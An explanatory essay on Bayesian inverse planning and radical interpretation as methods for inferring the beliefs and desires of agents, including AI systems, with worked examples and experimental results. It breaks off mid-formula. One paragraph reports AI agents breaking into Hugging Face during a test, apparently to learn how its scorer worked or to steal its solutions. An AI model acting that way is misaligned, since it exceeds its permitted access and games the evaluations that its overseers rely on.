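# Bayesian inverse planning as a method for inferring the beliefs and desires of AI systems

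## The problem of reading beliefs and desires from behaviour

Bayesian inverse planning infers what an agent believes and wants from what it does. It takes a model of planning, which turns beliefs and desires into actions, and runs it backwards to find the beliefs and desires that would best account for the agent's actions. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built models of this kind to explain how people infer one another's mental states. Philosophers had already posed a more general form of the task, called radical interpretation. AI systems that write, plan and act are a new and harder subject for it, because common sense about people may be a poor guide to what such a system wants or whether it believes anything.

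### One action, many explanations

Even in ordinary cases, different beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student, Harold, who walks from his dorm room to the campus library one Sunday morning and finds the door locked because the library closes on Sundays. The natural explanation is that Harold wants a book, believes the library has it, and wrongly believes the library is open. But he could take the same walk if he were almost certain the library was closed and needed the book so badly that a slim chance justified the trip. If he is holding a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the door is locked and be on his way to the night drop box. Baker and colleagues call the inference "ill-posed" because strength of belief and strength of desire trade off against each other, so an observer who knows neither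 cannot infer either one from the action alone.

A little arithmetic shows how the trade-off works. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone with credence 0.25 in rain today gives rain one chance in four. A *utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that desire has no obvious absolute scale as credence does, so a utility carries information only by comparison with other utilities. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with the agent's credences as the weights:

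EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the agent's credence that s is the actual state, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in s.

Suppose that staying in his room has utility 0 for Harold, the walk itself has utility −2, and getting the book adds 10. If his credence that the library is open is 0.8, the expected utility of walking there is 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. If his credence is only 0.05 but the book adds 160, the expected utility is 0.05 × (160 − 2) + 0.95 × (−2), which is also 6. The result is the same whenever his credence and the value he places on the book multiply to 8. If Harold always takes the better option, an observer who sees him walk can infer only that this product is at least 2.

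Asking Harold would help, but his answer is more behaviour to interpret. To learn from it, the observer must already assume that he wants to tell the truth and that his words mean what they seem to mean.

An observer who cannot single out one explanation can still rank the candidates, and the standard tool for that is *Bayes' rule*. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some behaviour is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the behaviour. In symbols:

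P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The hypothesis h is a combination of beliefs and desires, and d is the behaviour. P(h) is the *prior*, P(d | h) is the *likelihood* and P(h | d) is the *posterior*. P(d) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. These probabilities are the observer's, and they are easy to confuse with Harold's own credences. Harold's credence that the library is open, for example, is part of h, and the observer assigns a probability to his having that credence.

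The table applies the rule to Harold's walk with invented numbers, once for Sunday morning and once for midnight on a Saturday.

| What Harold believes and wants | Likelihood of the walk | Prior, Sunday morning | Posterior, Sunday morning | Prior, Saturday midnight | Posterior, Saturday midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an open library and wants a book | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
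| Is nearly sure it is closed and needs a book badly | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Does not want a book | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Harold's walk to the library on Sunday morning lowers the probability that he does not want a book from 0.78 to 0.04. It does not help distinguish hope from desperation, because both predict the walk equally well, and the ratio between them stays at its prior value of ten to one. At midnight on a Saturday, hardly anyone expects the library to be open, so the same walk points to desperate need. Baker and colleagues argue, without giving figures, that the desperate explanation becomes more likely if Harold turns up at midnight on Saturday and less likely if he turns up at noon on Tuesday.

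### Starting from nothing

Harold's observer already knows a great deal, including that Harold is a student, that he speaks a familiar language and that students sometimes want books. *Radical interpretation* is the task of working out an agent's beliefs and desires from non-mental facts about it, with none of them assumed known at the start. Donald Davidson named the programme in 1973, and David Lewis replied to him in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles that compose him, and who must "solve for the rest": what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis used this all-knowing interpreter to dramatize a question about how physical facts settle mental ones, and did not intend the task as a practical one.

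Davidson's interpreter has much less evidence. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson held that this evidence cannot include detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter must work out the meanings of the speaker's sentences and some of the speaker's beliefs together. Chalmers reads Davidson as starting from behaviour alone, while Lewis reads him as starting from the speaker's beliefs as the speaker would express them in his own, still untranslated, language.

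Inverse planning is closer to Davidson than to Lewis, since it works from an agent's actions and surroundings and ignores its internal workings. This loses little with human subjects, because nobody has a full description of a working brain, but with AI systems it leaves out available information. Chalmers describes a computational version of the task, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can know nearly all of these facts about an AI system, which in his view makes Lewis's imaginary exercise much closer to one they could carry out.

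Any version of the task needs a rule for preferring some attributions to others. *Charity* is the rule that an interpreter should prefer attributions that make the agent largely reasonable. Without something like it, no behaviour could count against any attribution. Whatever Harold did, an interpreter could say that he wants above all to stay in bed but is very bad at getting what he wants. Lewis mentions and improves on a crude form of charity, in which the interpreter ascribes his own beliefs and desires to Karl as far as possible. In the better form, the interpreter takes account of Karl's life and ascribes to him even the mistakes that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. This form easily allows for Harold's false belief about Sunday opening if he has never seen the timetable.

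Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, draws on Lewis's letters and later papers to argue that Lewis never required the agent to be ideally rational, only more rational than irrational overall. It is also unclear whose standards of rationality should count. *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, a critique of Davidson and Lewis, objects that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways. I see no reason in Harold's case to dismiss this objection, since an interpreter who has never badly needed a book may give desperation too little weight.

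Whereas charity concerns how to find out what an agent believes, *interpretationism* is the view that having a belief or desire consists in the fact that attributing it explains or predicts the agent's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They stress that very simple creatures could qualify as having beliefs and desires, and that the view does not presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), give a criterion that covers AI systems. A system has given beliefs and desires exactly when "the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires" predicts its actions sufficiently well. On other theories of mind, a system's internal workings matter too, so Goldstein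 and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a language model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

If interpretationism is right, an attribution of beliefs and desires that predicts a system's behaviour well enough is correct. Otherwise, the attribution is evidence about some further fact about the system, and it could be wrong even if it predicts well.

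Interpretationism also has trouble with cases like Harold's, where very different attributions predict behaviour equally well. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes this problem part of a trilemma. An interpreter who relies on existing decision theory either cannot settle on one interpretation, has a theory that does not apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that a radical interpreter cannot have. The argument assumes that there is a fact about what the agent believes and that interpretation must recover it. Davidson, by contrast, allowed that several interpretations might be equally acceptable. A method that spreads probability over interpretations does not have to settle on one, so the argument does not refute it outright, but the method must make an assumption to get around each of the three difficulties.

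### Making interpretation mechanical

Mechanizing interpretation means replacing the interpreter's judgement with a calculation whose parts somebody has to write down in advance. A person who watches Harold weighs a few explanations without listing them, but Baker and colleagues' model requires an explicit list. This list is the *hypothesis space*, the set of belief-desire combinations that the interpreter considers, in which a belief is a probability distribution over possible states of the world and a desire is a utility function. The model also requires a prior and a likelihood for each combination. The likelihood comes from a model of rational planning called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The calculation still relies on charity, because the likelihood includes the assumption that the agent chooses well, and the prior includes the interpreter's sense of what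 a reasonable agent believes and wants.

Anyone can inspect the model's assumptions and change the numbers, which they cannot do with an unaided human judgement. A critic who thinks desperate students are more common can raise their Sunday prior from 0.02 to 0.10 and lower the prior for students who do not want a book by the same amount. The posterior for desperation then rises from 0.09 to 0.32.

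The assumptions can still be wrong once they are written down. The table has no row for a Harold who is returning a book, so the calculation can never reach that answer, even if he has the book under his arm. A human observer would see the book and think of the drop box. Baker and colleagues were also trying to explain human judgements about minds, which is a reasonable aim in psychology. But a model can match those judgements closely and share their mistakes, so a close match leaves open how well the method would work on an agent that is not human.

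People already attribute beliefs and desires to AI systems by judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed to the agents a desire to learn how their test's automated scorer worked and a false belief about what it would check. An earlier account from OpenAI, as the news site The Decoder reported it, said instead that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions.

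Whether a calculation could improve on judgement in such a case depends on how a model estimates beliefs and desires from a series of actions, how well its estimates have compared with people's, what happens when the agent plans badly, and who chooses the hypotheses and priors. Some differences in belief and desire may have no effect on behaviour at all. Can an observer still infer an agent's understanding of how its environment works? Do language models act consistently enough for a single credence to predict what they do across different questions? If so, is that number the system's degree of belief, or only a convenient summary of its behaviour?

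## How the model gets from actions to beliefs and desires

Baker and colleagues began with an easier task than explaining Harold's walk, one in which the observer has to infer only a goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, set out the approach in a short conference paper. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed it with animated figures that walk through a maze towards one of three marked places. Every step costs the figure something until it arrives, so a figure that plans well takes a short route. To infer the goal, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the figure's steps:

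P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The inference depends on the routes the figure could have taken as well as the one it took. If the figure walks round a wall that has a gap offering a short cut to goal B, B becomes less probable, because a figure heading for B would probably have used the gap.

This model assumes that the figure can see the whole maze, so its beliefs match the maze and the observer doesn't have to infer them. The assumption fails when an agent has to search for something. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean (K), one Lebanese (L) and one Mexican (M), but there are only two parking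 spots. The student can see K in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past K, rounds the building, sees L, and goes back to K. An observer who assumes that he knew where the trucks were can only treat the detour as a mistake. A better explanation is that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly thought M was behind the building.

Baker and colleagues built the Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) model for cases like this one. They published one version in 2011 and a revised one in 2017. Both versions add the student's belief as a step between what he sees and what he does.

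### What the agent sees and believes

BToM treats the student as an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process models an agent that acts in steps, where the result of each action depends only on the current state of the world and the action. The 2009 maze is an example. "Partially observable" means the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on its beliefs about the rest.

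| Part of the POMDP | What it specifies | In the food-truck model |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world could be | The student's position on a grid, and which truck is in which spot |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Step north, south, east or west; stay; eat |
| Transition probabilities | How actions change the state | A step usually succeeds, and a step into a wall does nothing |
| Observation probabilities | What the agent may see in each state | Whatever lies in the student's line of sight |
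| Rewards | The utility of each action in each state | A gain from eating that depends on the truck, and a cost for acting |

Later work has kept this structure. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) gives nearly the same list but adds a set of goals and a discount factor, a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

The student knows his own position and the layout of the campus. He is uncertain only about the trucks. He can see K, so the far spot must hold L, M or nothing. His belief is a probability distribution over these three arrangements. He might have credence 0.6 that M is there, 0.3 that L is there and 0.1 that the spot is empty.

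This notion of belief is narrow. The student can be wrong about which truck is where, but not about how walking or seeing works, and he has no beliefs about anything the modeller left out of the states. Baker and colleagues contrast this notion with beliefs that people express in language, such as Harold's belief that the morning star is less beautiful than the evening star, and much less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is. They call it an open question whether BToM can extend to such beliefs.

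What the student sees depends on where he stands. The model uses his *isovist*, the region of the map that he could see by turning all the way round on the spot, with buildings blocking the view. Each new view changes his credences by Bayes' rule. In the 2011 version, Baker and colleagues write the update as:

bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) × bₜ₋₁(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement of the trucks, xₜ is the student's position at step t, and oₜ is what he sees from there. His credence in y is bₜ₋₁(y) before the update and bₜ(y) after it. As long as the building blocks his view of the far spot, what he sees is equally probable whether the spot holds L, M or nothing, so his credences stay at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. When he rounds the corner, he sees L. The probability of this view is 0 if the spot holds M or nothing, so those two credences drop to 0 and his credence in L rises to 1.

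Baker and colleagues also allow for inattention. With a small probability ν, the student gets an ambiguous view, as if he had failed to notice something in plain sight. If such a lapse is equally likely whatever is at the spot, it doesn't change his credences.

In BToM, therefore, the student applies Bayes' rule to what he sees, and the observer applies it to what the student does. Assuming that the student follows the rule is very charitable, since it means he draws exactly the right conclusion from everything he sees and never forgets any of it.

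### What the agent wants and does

The model represents the student's desires as a utility for eating at each truck. In the 2011 version, each utility has seven possible values, from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, which makes 343 combinations for the three trucks. Each action reduces his total utility by 1, and he gains and loses nothing more once he has eaten. The penalty for each action makes the length of a detour informative. Without it, he would look behind the building for even a tiny chance of a slightly better lunch, so looking there would reveal little about how much he wanted M or how likely he thought he was to find it.

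His tastes stay fixed during the walk, but his beliefs change. So when he sees L and turns back, the observer must conclude that he turned back because of what he had just learned, not because he had suddenly stopped liking Lebanese food.

To get from beliefs and utilities to actions, the model has to work out how good each action is, including what it leads to later. The standard way to do this gives every action a value Q. With the agent's position left out to keep it short, the equation is:

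Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(bₒ)

R(b, a) is the utility that an agent with belief b expects from action a itself, minus the action's cost. The sum is over the observations the agent might make next. Each observation o would leave it with a new belief bₒ, and V(bₒ) is the value of the best action available to it from then on. This extends the expected utility formula used for Harold's walk from a single choice to a series of choices, with learning in between.

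The value of an action includes what the agent will learn from it, so the agent will sometimes take extra steps to find something out. Baker and colleagues gave the student no separate desire for information. Even so, the model predicts that if the building had a window he could see through but not climb through, he would sometimes go to it first, provided it was closer than the corner. Baker and colleagues describe such behaviour as an implicit goal of finding out, which arises from an ordinary plan to get lunch.

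People do not always take the best action, and a model that required them to would collapse at the first misstep, because every hypothesis that made the misstep suboptimal would get probability 0. The *softmax choice rule* avoids this by making better actions more probable without making them certain. In the 2011 notation:

P(a | b, x, y) ∝ exp(β × Q(b, x, y, a))

To get the probability of an action, take the exponential of β times its value and divide by the sum of the same quantity over all the available actions. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, and the larger it is, the more reliably the agent picks the better action. With only two options, the rule depends on how much better one is than the other. If action a beats the alternative by G, then:

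P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × G))

When G is 0, the agent chooses a with probability one half. When G is negative, it may still choose a, but with a lower probability.

In the 2011 version, the softmax rule uses values computed from an optimal plan. The agent therefore evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, even though the rule allows it to make a mistake at any step. Baker and colleagues chose β to fit the judgements of people who watched the agent, so β describes how reliable those people seem to think the agent is, which may differ from how reliable it actually is.

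### Running the model backwards

So far the model runs forwards, from a situation to an action. The 2017 version sets out the reverse inference for a single event, in which the student looks, revises his belief and acts:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The left-hand side is what the observer wants to know, the probability of a complete account of the student given his action (A). The account consists of his beliefs (B) before (B₀) and after (B₁) he looks, his desires (D), what he perceives (P), and the situation (S). The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left, because that follows the order in which things happen.

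Pr(B₀, D, S) is the observer's prior. It is the probability, before the student does anything, that he has these initial credences and tastes in this situation.

The model uses the isovist to compute Pr(P | S), the probability that a person in situation S sees P. If the building stands between the student and the far spot, the model assigns zero probability to any account in which he sees the truck there.

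Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the probability that the student ends up with credences B₁ after starting with B₀ and seeing P. In the 2011 version, the student updates by a fixed rule, so this factor is 1 for the belief that the rule produces and 0 for any other. This rules out explanations in which the student sees L and still expects M.

The planning calculation and the softmax rule give Pr(A | B₁, D), the probability of the action given the student's beliefs and desires. This probability does not depend directly on the situation, so the trucks influence his choice only through what he believes about them. He may therefore walk past one truck because he believes that another he prefers is further on, even if it is not there.

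The full model repeats this for every step of the walk. It then gives the probability of each combination of beliefs and utilities at a given moment, based on the whole path, including the steps after that moment. When the student passes K, the observer can infer that he prefers L or M (or both) to K and thinks he has a good chance of finding what he prefers. When he then sees L and walks back to K, only a desire for M explains the detour. The last part of the path is therefore evidence of what he believed when he left his office. Baker and colleagues compare the computation to the forward-backward algorithm, a standard method for inferring hidden states at each point in a sequence from evidence on both sides of it.

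The situation S is also on the left-hand side, so the observer doesn't have to know it beforehand. Suppose the observer cannot see behind the building, and the student goes around it and does not return. The best explanation is that he found a truck there and likes it better than K. The observer learns about the world by assuming that the student responded sensibly to what he saw.

### An example with two trucks

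An example with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. An agent stands beside food truck K, where eating has a utility of 10 for it. It can eat there at once, or it can walk round a building to see whether truck M is on the other side, which reduces its utility by 2. If it decides not to eat on that side, walking back to K reduces its utility by another 2. The observer considers two possible desires and two possible beliefs. Eating at M has a utility of either 20 or 0 for the agent, and the agent thinks the probability that M is there is either 0.9 or 0.1.

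The agent that wants M and is confident of finding it has credence 0.9 that M is there. If M is there, looking yields 20 − 2 = 18. If M is missing, the agent walks back and ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. The expected value of looking is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 6 = 16.8, which is 6.8 more than the 10 it would get by staying. With credence p instead of 0.9, the expected gain from looking is 12p − 4. Looking is therefore worthwhile if p is above one third, and at p = 0.1 it has an expected loss of 2.8.

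An agent that values M at 0 will walk back to K whatever it finds. It always ends up with 6, so looking leaves it 4 worse off, regardless of p.

With β = 0.5, the confident agent that wants M looks with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3.4)) = 0.968. The table gives this probability for each of the four hypotheses. The observer starts by giving each one a probability of 0.25. The last three columns show the posteriors after the agent looks, and then after each of the two actions it might take if M turns out to be there.

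| Worth of M | Credence that M is there | Gain from looking | Probability of looking | Posterior: it looks | Posterior: it finds M and eats there | Posterior: it finds M and walks back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +6.8 | 0.968 | 0.689 | 0.827 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −2.8 | 0.198 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.494 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.494 |

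Because the priors are equal, the posterior for each hypothesis after the agent looks is the probability of looking under that hypothesis divided by the sum of all four such probabilities, 1.404. Adding the posteriors for the first two rows gives a probability of 0.83 that the agent wants M. Adding those for the first and third gives 0.77 that it had the high credence. If the agent had stayed and eaten at K, these probabilities would have been 0.32 and 0.35. Staying would have nearly ruled out the hypothesis that the agent wants M and had the high credence, and left the other three about equally likely.

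The conclusions about desire and belief are *coupled*, which means new information about one changes the other. Suppose a reliable source tells the observer that the agent wants M. The probability that the agent had the high credence then rises from 0.77 to 0.83. If the source says instead that the agent does not want M, that probability falls to 0.50, its value before the agent moved.

The agent's next action can have the same effect without any informant. Once the agent has rounded the corner and seen M, it is certain that M is there, whatever it believed before, so its choice between eating at M and going back to K depends only on its tastes. Eating at M is worth 12 more than going back if the agent wants M and 8 less if it does not, so under the softmax rule it eats there with probability 0.998 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. If it eats at M, the observer becomes almost certain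 that it wanted M, and the probability that it started with the high credence rises from 0.77 to 0.83. If it goes back to K, that probability falls to 0.50, because the first walk now looks like a mistake by an agent that had nothing to gain from it, and such a mistake is equally likely at either credence.

This happens because the agent's credence affects its behaviour only when something it wants depends on whether M is there. If M is worth 0 to it, it looks with probability 0.119 at either credence, so even seeing it make the same choice a hundred times would give the observer no evidence about its credence. The 0.77 is an average over two cases. The agent wants M with probability 0.83, in which case looking is good evidence of a high credence. With probability 0.17 it does not want M, and looking is then no evidence about its credence. To find out what an agent believes about a question,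 an observer needs to see it make a choice whose value to the agent depends on the answer.

Baker and colleagues explain why beliefs are generally harder to infer than desires. When a person reaches for a glass, her hand moves towards what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in the glass.

### Joint inference

Baker and colleagues call the observer's reasoning in such a case *joint inference*. They mean that the observer's hypotheses are combinations of beliefs and desires, and that when the observer explains a complete series of actions, conclusions about the agent's beliefs inform conclusions about its desires, or the reverse. The four rows of the table are hypotheses of this kind. An observer who kept only the two totals, 0.83 and 0.77, would lose the connection between the belief and the desire. Multiplying the totals gives a probability of 0.64 that the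 agent both wants M and is confident of finding it, but the correct figure is 0.69.

Baker and colleagues present joint inference as a description of what the mind computes (what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level), not of the steps by which it does so (the algorithmic level). They do not claim that people run through such a table in their heads, although their program does consider all the combinations at once. They point out that this could become unmanageable in more complex settings, and that people might reach coupled conclusions with less computation by alternating between beliefs and desires. For example, an observer of the food trucks could begin by treating all initial beliefs as equally likely, use the whole path to infer which truck the student likes best, and then use that preference to work out what he must have expected when he set off.

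The same distinction applies to the planning inside the model. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, so it is hard to believe that people do it exactly. Baker and colleagues used approximate methods, which work well in worlds as small as theirs, and note that modern solvers can solve some problems with millions of states. They leave open which approximation, if any, resembles what people do. The model also does not settle whether people apply a theory of how rational agents behave or imagine themselves in the agent's place and run their own planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues consider both readings compatible with the equations.

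Inverse planning requires an algorithm, and a person or program must also decide which variables belong in the model. Baker and colleagues chose the variables by hand for their food-truck model. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that chooses them automatically. The system proposes a model for each question about an agent's mental state, performs the Bayesian inference, and then adjusts the model, for example by changing which earlier steps it takes into account.

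The model also assumes only that observers expect others to act more or less rationally in particular situations, not that people really are rational. According to Baker and colleagues, observers practise "explanation by rationalization", attributing whatever mental states make the behaviour look most reasonable in its context. Baker and colleagues think these attributions are most likely to be correct in settings like the food trucks, where an agent moves through space towards something it wants and mainly needs to limit its effort. People may well plan efficiently in such settings and expect others to do the same. In other settings, Baker and colleagues suggest, observers may overestimate how rational people are.

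## What the experiments with people tested

In two experiments reported in a 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues showed people walks like the student's and asked them what the walker wanted and believed. They judged BToM by how closely its inferences matched people's answers.

### Rating desires and beliefs

The first experiment used 78 animations of the food-truck scene, which varied the buildings, the student's starting point and route, and whether one or two trucks were on campus. Sixteen people from MIT's pool of research participants watched every animation, with the student's field of view marked on the screen. They rated on a seven-point scale how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far spot held L, M or nothing.

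For each walk, BToM gave an average utility for each truck and an average credence for each arrangement, weighted by the posterior. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 of the 78 scenarios. The model's figures correlated with the participants' mean ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line. The researchers fitted each model to a random part of the scenarios, scored it on the rest, and took the median of 100,000 repetitions, so that models with more adjustable settings would gain no unfair advantage.

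The model also matched people's judgments on details that nobody had built into it. When the student rounds the building, sees a truck and pauses, both the model and the participants treat the pause as weak evidence that he was hoping for a different truck. If the far spot is empty, the pause gives no evidence about which of the two missing trucks he wanted.

The figure of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it reflects agreement about seven types of scenario more than 73 separate successes. The types differ in how many trucks are present and what the student does. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues had controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable correlation with those ratings. Belief ratings did change with small changes in the layout, and the model predicted part of that variation.

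### The rival models

Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. The motion heuristic leaves out mental states and adds up cues, such as whether he moves towards a truck, using weights fitted to the participants' ratings. The last column of the table gives the results of the second experiment, in which people judged where three food carts were.

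| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief failed to match participants' judgments about the student's beliefs, which shows that participants were not simply reporting where the trucks really were. TrueBelief and NoCost also matched their judgments about his desires less well than BToM did, as expected if people infer beliefs and desires together. An observer who gets the student's beliefs wrong, or ignores the effort of a detour, will misjudge what the student wants.

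The motion heuristic, which used a few cues about where the student was heading, predicted people's belief ratings about as well as BToM's full model of planning did. Baker and colleagues point out that the heuristic's belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation inside them, and that it did worst of all the models on desires. It also needed ten fitted weights for this experiment and another 48 for the next. These are good reasons to prefer BToM as a general theory of how people infer mental states, but the heuristic's performance on beliefs still matters to anyone who mainly wants to know about credences.

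Baker and colleagues reported similar results from an earlier analysis in 2011, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, compared with 0.61 and 0.39 for a model whose agent never learns from what it sees. They used only the 54 animations that ran to the end, because many participants had found the unfinished ones confusing. The 2011 and 2017 papers describe the same number of scenarios and the same participants, including one man whose ratings the researchers dropped because he had not understood the instructions. The papers look like two analyses of one experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

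### Inferring what the agent saw

In the second experiment, participants knew what the agent wanted and had to work out what he had found. Baker and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 176. Three food carts, A, B and C, stood in the north, west and east halls, in an order that participants could not see. The agent liked A best and C least. A and B might be closed, but C was always open. The six possible orders of the carts and four combinations of open and closed made 24 possible worlds. For each of 19 paths, participants rated how likely each order was.

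On one path, the agent sees what is in the north hall, checks the west hall, then returns to the north hall to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. The agent walked away from the north cart at first, so that cart was not an open A. He then came back without checking the east hall, so he must have found A closed in the west. He would not have settled for C in the north while B might still be open in the east, so the north cart must have been B.

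BToM's correlation with the participants' ratings was 0.91, and no rival scored above 0.63. This is stronger evidence against the motion heuristic than the first experiment provides, because people still seem to have reasoned about what the agent saw and wanted, even though the question was about carts. The heuristic's 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.10 to 0.83, but all of it is below BToM's interval of 0.86 to 0.94.

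### The five walks that made no sense

Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the first experiment's main analysis because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. In these scenarios, the 2011 paper explains, the student starts on the right and walks around the building by the left, although the right-hand route would have been more efficient whatever he wanted or believed about the trucks. They found that these scenarios produced most of the largest differences between the model's inferences and the participants'.

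The exclusion is defensible in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour. But anyone who did the same when interpreting an AI system would discard the strongest evidence against the model. If they drop all the actions that are irrational under every hypothesis, the remaining actions will look rational whatever the system is like.

The hypothesis space may also be at fault, as it was when the table for Harold had no row for returning a book. A real student might take the long way because he thinks the short one is blocked or because he wants to walk with a friend, and BToM includes neither possibility.

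The posterior alone doesn't show when this happens. The softmax choice rule gives every possible path some probability, so the calculation always produces a posterior. Suppose that two hypotheses start out equally probable, and that the observed path has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under one and 1 in 100,000 under the other. Their posteriors are 0.91 and 0.09, the same as if the likelihoods were 0.9 and 0.09. To notice the problem, the interpreter has to look at P(d), the overall probability that the model gives to the behaviour. Any long series of actions has a low probability, so the useful comparison is with a rival model that predicts actions without referring to beliefs and desires. If the rival predicts the behaviour better, a high posterior shows only that a hypothesis is the least bad of those considered.

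### Agreement with observers and truth about the agent

The student in the first experiment was a shape on a screen, with no beliefs for participants or the model to get right. His paths were made by combining starting points with routes, not planned by a program with credences and utilities. When a participant and the model both concluded that he expected to find M, their agreement therefore couldn't show that either was correct. The second experiment also used paths from a list of possibilities, and Baker and colleagues scored the model against what participants thought about the carts.

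Baker and colleagues estimated the rationality parameter β from the same judgements, getting 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. Neither value indicates how reliably a particular AI system chooses.

The correlations also don't show that the model gets the size of a credence right, even as a prediction of what people would say. If participants put the student's credences in three scenarios at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model puts them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is still 1. Moreover, the participants gave ratings from 1 to 7 rather than credences, and Baker and colleagues converted these ratings to a probability scale.

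In his 2012 doctoral thesis, Baker takes his experiments as evidence that people expect others to act near-optimally in tasks like finding food. He says that whether people actually act this way still needs an empirical test. The system in *AutoToM* nevertheless uses this theory of how observers interpret actions to answer questions about what agents believe and want. Those answers have to be correct, and agreement with observers is at best indirect evidence that they are.

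Observers also disagree with one another. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012) showed 103 children aged three to six and 54 adults a cartoon in which a bunny wants one of three fruits. One fruit lands in plain sight, one rolls behind a wall, and one falls off the platform and disappears. In the version that tests joint inference, the bunny walks past the visible fruit, looks behind the wall, and returns to the visible fruit. As with the student's detour, the best explanation is that he was looking for the missing fruit.

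Across all versions of the film, the correlation with BToM was 0.94 for adults' answers and 0.72 for those of three- and four-year-olds. The youngest children's answers best fitted a model that treats whatever the bunny picks as his favourite (0.90). Richardson and colleagues conclude that joint inference develops gradually, although they allow that young children may expect less efficiency from others or have trouble looking past the bunny's final choice. A model with desires but no beliefs also had a correlation of 0.92 with adults' answers, so the evidence for joint inference comes mainly from the detour. A model that matched four-year-olds would often infer a different favourite for the same bunny than one that matched adults, and matching the children would not make its inferences correct.

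### Are people's attributions usually right?

One could reply that adults are good at reading other people, so a model that agrees with them should usually be right too. This is most plausible for finding food, chasing and escaping, which Baker describes as ancient tasks that people practise and watch all their lives.

To check this directly, researchers need agents whose real states they know. IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a summary of work by trainees at Rutgers University, describes a virtual world whose agents move about, eat, and start or avoid fights. People watching the agents correctly identified their hidden states 52 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. People can therefore infer some hidden states of artificial agents, but these observers were still wrong almost half the time, and identifying a state such as fleeing is easier than estimating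 a credence.

Even if observers are often right, a model that agrees with them may not share their success. Write r(M,O) for the correlation between the model and the observers over some set of cases, r(O,T) for the correlation between the observers and the truth, and r(M,T) for the one between the model and the truth. The first two put a lower limit on the third:

r(M,T) ≥ r(M,O) × r(O,T) − √[(1 − r(M,O)²) × (1 − r(O,T)²)]

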